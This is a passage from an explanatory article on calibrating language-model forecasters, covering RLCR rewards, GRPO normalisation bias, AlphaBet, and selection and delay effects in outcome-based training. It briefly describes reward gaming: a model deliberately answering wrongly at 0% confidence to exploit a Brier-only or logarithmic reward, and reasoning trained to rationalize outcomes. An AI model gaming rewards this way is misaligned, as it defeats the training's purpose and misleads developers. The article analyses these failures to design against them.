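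In the earlier example about economic growth, everyone expected 2% and one forecaster had equally reliable private evidence of 4%, so the honest forecast was 3%. If all the rivals were honest, this forecaster's best entry would be 4%, based on the private evidence alone. When everyone exaggerates, the rivals spread out and there is less to gain by moving away from them. In the resulting equilibrium, the forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5 and says about 3.24%. The forecaster who wanted to look well informed to a trusting market said 2.5% with the same evidence.

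Readers who know how the contest works could undo this exaggeration, because each forecast still corresponds to one piece of evidence. A contest about a yes-or-no event can be worse. Suppose three forecasters say 60%, 70% and 90%, and the best Brier score wins. The 90% forecast wins if the event happens, and the 60% forecast wins if it doesn't. The 70% forecast never wins, even if 70% is the correct probability. Developers would create this kind of contest if they sampled several forecasts from a model, kept only the one closest to the outcome and trained the model to imitate it.

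### Scoring an answer and the confidence in it

In many tasks the model must choose an answer as well as state a probability. A company might ask which of five product designs will sell best and how sure the model is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) for such tasks. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A right answer earns 0.99 with 90% confidence and 0.75 with 50% confidence. A wrong one loses 0.81 with 90% confidence and 0.25 with 50% confidence.

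If the Brier term were the only reward, a model could earn the highest possible reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. RLCR prevents this by adding a full point for a right answer, while the Brier term can never subtract more than one point. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The deliberately wrong answer earns 0, an answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real confidence in it.

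The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues prove that it can favour wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and the penalty uses natural logarithms, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher on average by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A larger reward for right answers narrows this range, but no finite reward eliminates it.

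The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one needed paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They trained another copy with a plain right-or-wrong reward. In a separate experiment, they trained both versions on 15,000 mathematics problems. "Other tasks" in the table means question sets the model had not trained on.

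| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
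| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Isha Puri, a lead researcher, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. The results support this only for tasks not used for training, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 in one case and from 0.45 to 0.49 in another. The error fell on the tasks used for training.

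Higher accuracy probably explains that fall. A model that gives 100% confidence every time and is right 63.0% of the time has a calibration error of 0.37, which is what the researchers measured on HotpotQA. The same arithmetic gives 0.46 for the other tasks. Right-or-wrong training therefore seems to have left the model with near-total confidence in every answer, and its calibration error shrank only where it answered more questions correctly. The original model already averaged about 93% confidence, so training had little room to raise its confidence further.

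The comparison slightly favours RLCR because the right-or-wrong version had never practised stating its confidence. To check how much this mattered, the researchers gave that version the RLCR prompt, which told it to analyse its uncertainty first. The reward clearly mattered much more than the prompt. With the prompt, the right-or-wrong version's error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip its analysis.

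A separate model trained to judge the right-or-wrong model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and equally well on mathematics. RLCR's main advantage was its lower error on the other tasks, at least after HotpotQA training (0.21 against 0.24). It also needs only one model. An error of 0.21 is still large, though, and RLCR sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

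### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts the score

Developers can choose a proper score and still lose its benefits in the training algorithm. GRPO first subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each attempt's score, which is harmless, but it then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which can undo the benefits of a proper score.

Suppose the true chance of success is 60% and a model makes two attempts, forecasting 80% in one and 90% in the other. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.03. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast is better by 0.17. On average, the 80% forecast is better by 0.05. With only two attempts per question, dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so only how often each forecast wins matters. The 90% forecast wins 60% of the time, so training now favours it, even though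 the Brier score is a proper score and favours the 80% forecast.

Larger groups have a milder version of the problem. When most attempts are above 50%, their scores are closer together if the event happens than if it doesn't. The division therefore magnifies the reward for boldness when it succeeds and shrinks the penalty when it fails. Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for this effect. If the attempts are close together and the group is large, the formula implies that training pushes the forecast toward the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true chance and the current forecast are both 60%, each has odds of 1.5, so the forecast is pushed toward odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. When the forecast reaches 69%, the target moves to 77%, and so on toward certainty.

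Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They trained a simple model that could output any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With standard GRPO, it ended up outputting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

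They also trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on real experiments in which biologists turned down one gene in human cells. The model had to predict how likely this was to have a strong effect on a particular pattern of gene activity. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. A developer could get a better result than 0.292 with the division by stopping sooner, because the model's score on validation questions began to fall early in training. The researchers kept training so that they could compare all the versions at the same point.

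These experiments used the logarithmic score. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the bias for the Brier score without training a model and found the same pattern.

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where the division doesn't always cause overconfidence. With a large group of attempts, the training target for each outcome is its true probability divided by how much the attempts' scores would vary if it occurred, rescaled so that the targets add up to 100%. Suppose three designs have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the bestseller. If the scores vary half as much when the favourite wins as when either of the others does, the targets become about 67%, 20% and 13%, which is overconfident. If they vary twice as much, the targets become 33%, 40% and 27%, which are closer together than the true probabilities and put the second design ahead of the favourite.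 Outcome training with a proper score could therefore teach a form of hedging just because of how the algorithm processes the scores.

In *AlphaBet*'s training runs, the division made forecasts too sharp. It worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores, whichever one served as the reward, but barely changed accuracy. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

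### Several early forecasts, one outcome

*AlphaBet* gets more training from each outcome by asking for forecasts on several dates before the event. The model searches for news, reads articles, runs calculations if needed, and gives a probability for every possible outcome. On each date it can find only articles published by then. After the event, the developers score all the forecasts against the same result, using the Brier score without GRPO's division.

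A developer can collect forecasts early and wait for the outcome before scoring them. For the coffee machine, it could collect forecasts before the launch, after one quarter and after a year, then score all three when the two years are up. The best forecast is different at each date because the evidence is different, and the proper score rewards the model for giving its honest estimate each time. But all three scores depend on the same outcome, so an unlucky result would count against all of them. Three dates therefore don't average out luck as well as three separate products would.

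*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air on 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events, and tested it on later events from two benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. The paper's Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.680 |
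| Original model | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made long before the outcome. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions had the same amount of training at each step, but the version with several dates was trained on almost four times as many different tasks, so some of its advantage may have come from that variety. To separate the effect of variety from the effect of using several dates, researchers would need to train a third version on one date from each of about 4,000 events.

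To find out what the model had learned, the researchers saved the articles that the original and trained models had found, and had several models forecast from each set. Every model's Brier score was better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. Some of it didn't depend on evidence, since the trained model was also better by 0.035 without any articles.

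The researchers also gave a version of the model a notebook to carry from each date to the next, but its scores were slightly worse. They suspect this is because they rewarded each date separately, so the model got no credit for notes that improved later forecasts. The trained model remained less accurate than the crowd on the logarithmic score, although training closed almost half of the gap.

### Choosing training examples by their outcome

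Halawi and colleagues used outcomes to select examples for a model to imitate. For each training question and date, they generated 16 forecasts with written reasoning. They kept a forecast only if its Brier score beat the crowd's and its probability was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's. They then averaged each kept forecast with the crowd's and trained the model to give that average. Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed, and they used the most recent 6,000 to fine-tune GPT-4.

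When the crowd forecasts 60%, the target is therefore at most 67.5%, so the rule lets the model depart from the crowd by no more than 7.5 points.

The researchers added the distance limit and the averaging because selecting forecasts by outcome can cause overconfidence. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 60% is correct and the model always forecasts 75%. The researchers keep the model's forecast when the event happens and discard it, without a penalty, when it doesn't. Every remaining example then trains the model to forecast 67.5%, the average of the two forecasts. Without the two safeguards, a model that always forecast 95% would learn to keep doing so.

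The safeguards also reject some bold forecasts that are justified. If the model has strong evidence for a 95% forecast and the crowd says 60%, its forecast fails the distance test even when the event happens. When the crowd is nearly certain and correct, only forecasts that are even more certain can pass. A model that tends to hedge will seldom make such forecasts, so it gets few examples of very low probabilities to learn from. This may be one reason the finished system rarely gave such probabilities. Fine-tuning still improved the system's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179.

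### What waiting costs

Outcomes are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast can be wrong. Xu and colleagues add that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that rationalizes what happened.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* discusses rubrics, or written criteria for good research, as an alternative that gives feedback sooner. But with rubrics, a grader again judges the forecast before the outcome is known. A rubric that favours cautious language could teach hedging, as OpenAI's instructions to its contractors may have done.

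Developers can avoid the delay by training on past events and hiding everything published after the forecast date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and a model that searched for its own evidence. They based its reward on the Brier score and showed it each question only once. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per forecast instead of 3.8.

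This works less well for long forecasts, because the model's training data may already include the outcomes. *AlphaBet* used only events that came after the release of its starting model in July 2025. A developer taking the same precaution with two-year sales forecasts would have to start from a model at least two years old.

The other option is to train on live questions. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs on a daily cycle. At 8 p.m., it collects questions that should have answers by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85 degrees Fahrenheit. It keeps 500 of about 2,000 candidates, balanced across subjects. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The system stores these forecasts and, the following evening, looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier scores and updates the model.

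Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days, saved a copy after each day and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on. The models could see betting odds and prediction markets during their searches, so they may have learned partly to look up what other people thought.

About 36% of the questions had no answer the system could retrieve on time, even though they were chosen to resolve overnight. Some sources published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions after one try, which Han and colleagues acknowledge wastes useful outcomes. Longer delays would also make the stored forecasts outdated. After two years, the developers of the coffee machine forecaster would be scoring answers from a model they had probably replaced several times.

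Discarding unresolved questions can also bias training. Suppose 60 of 100 new products succeed, and companies announce 90% of the successes on time but only half of the failures. The developer sees 54 successes and 20 failures, and the model learns a base rate of 73% instead of 60%.

Questions with a deadline have a similar problem. Halawi and colleagues note that when a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, it can resolve early only if the thing happens. If the questions ask whether various coffee machines will each sell 100,000 units within two years, the only ones to resolve in the first six months will be about machines that have already sold that many. Training on only the questions resolved so far would teach the model to be too optimistic, even with a proper score. The remedy is to wait until the deadline has passed for every question in the batch, including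 those that resolved early.

Some questions never resolve. If the company never tries a lower price, nobody will find out how the coffee machine would have sold at that price, so a developer who wants to reward a forecast of those sales has to rely on a grader's estimate.
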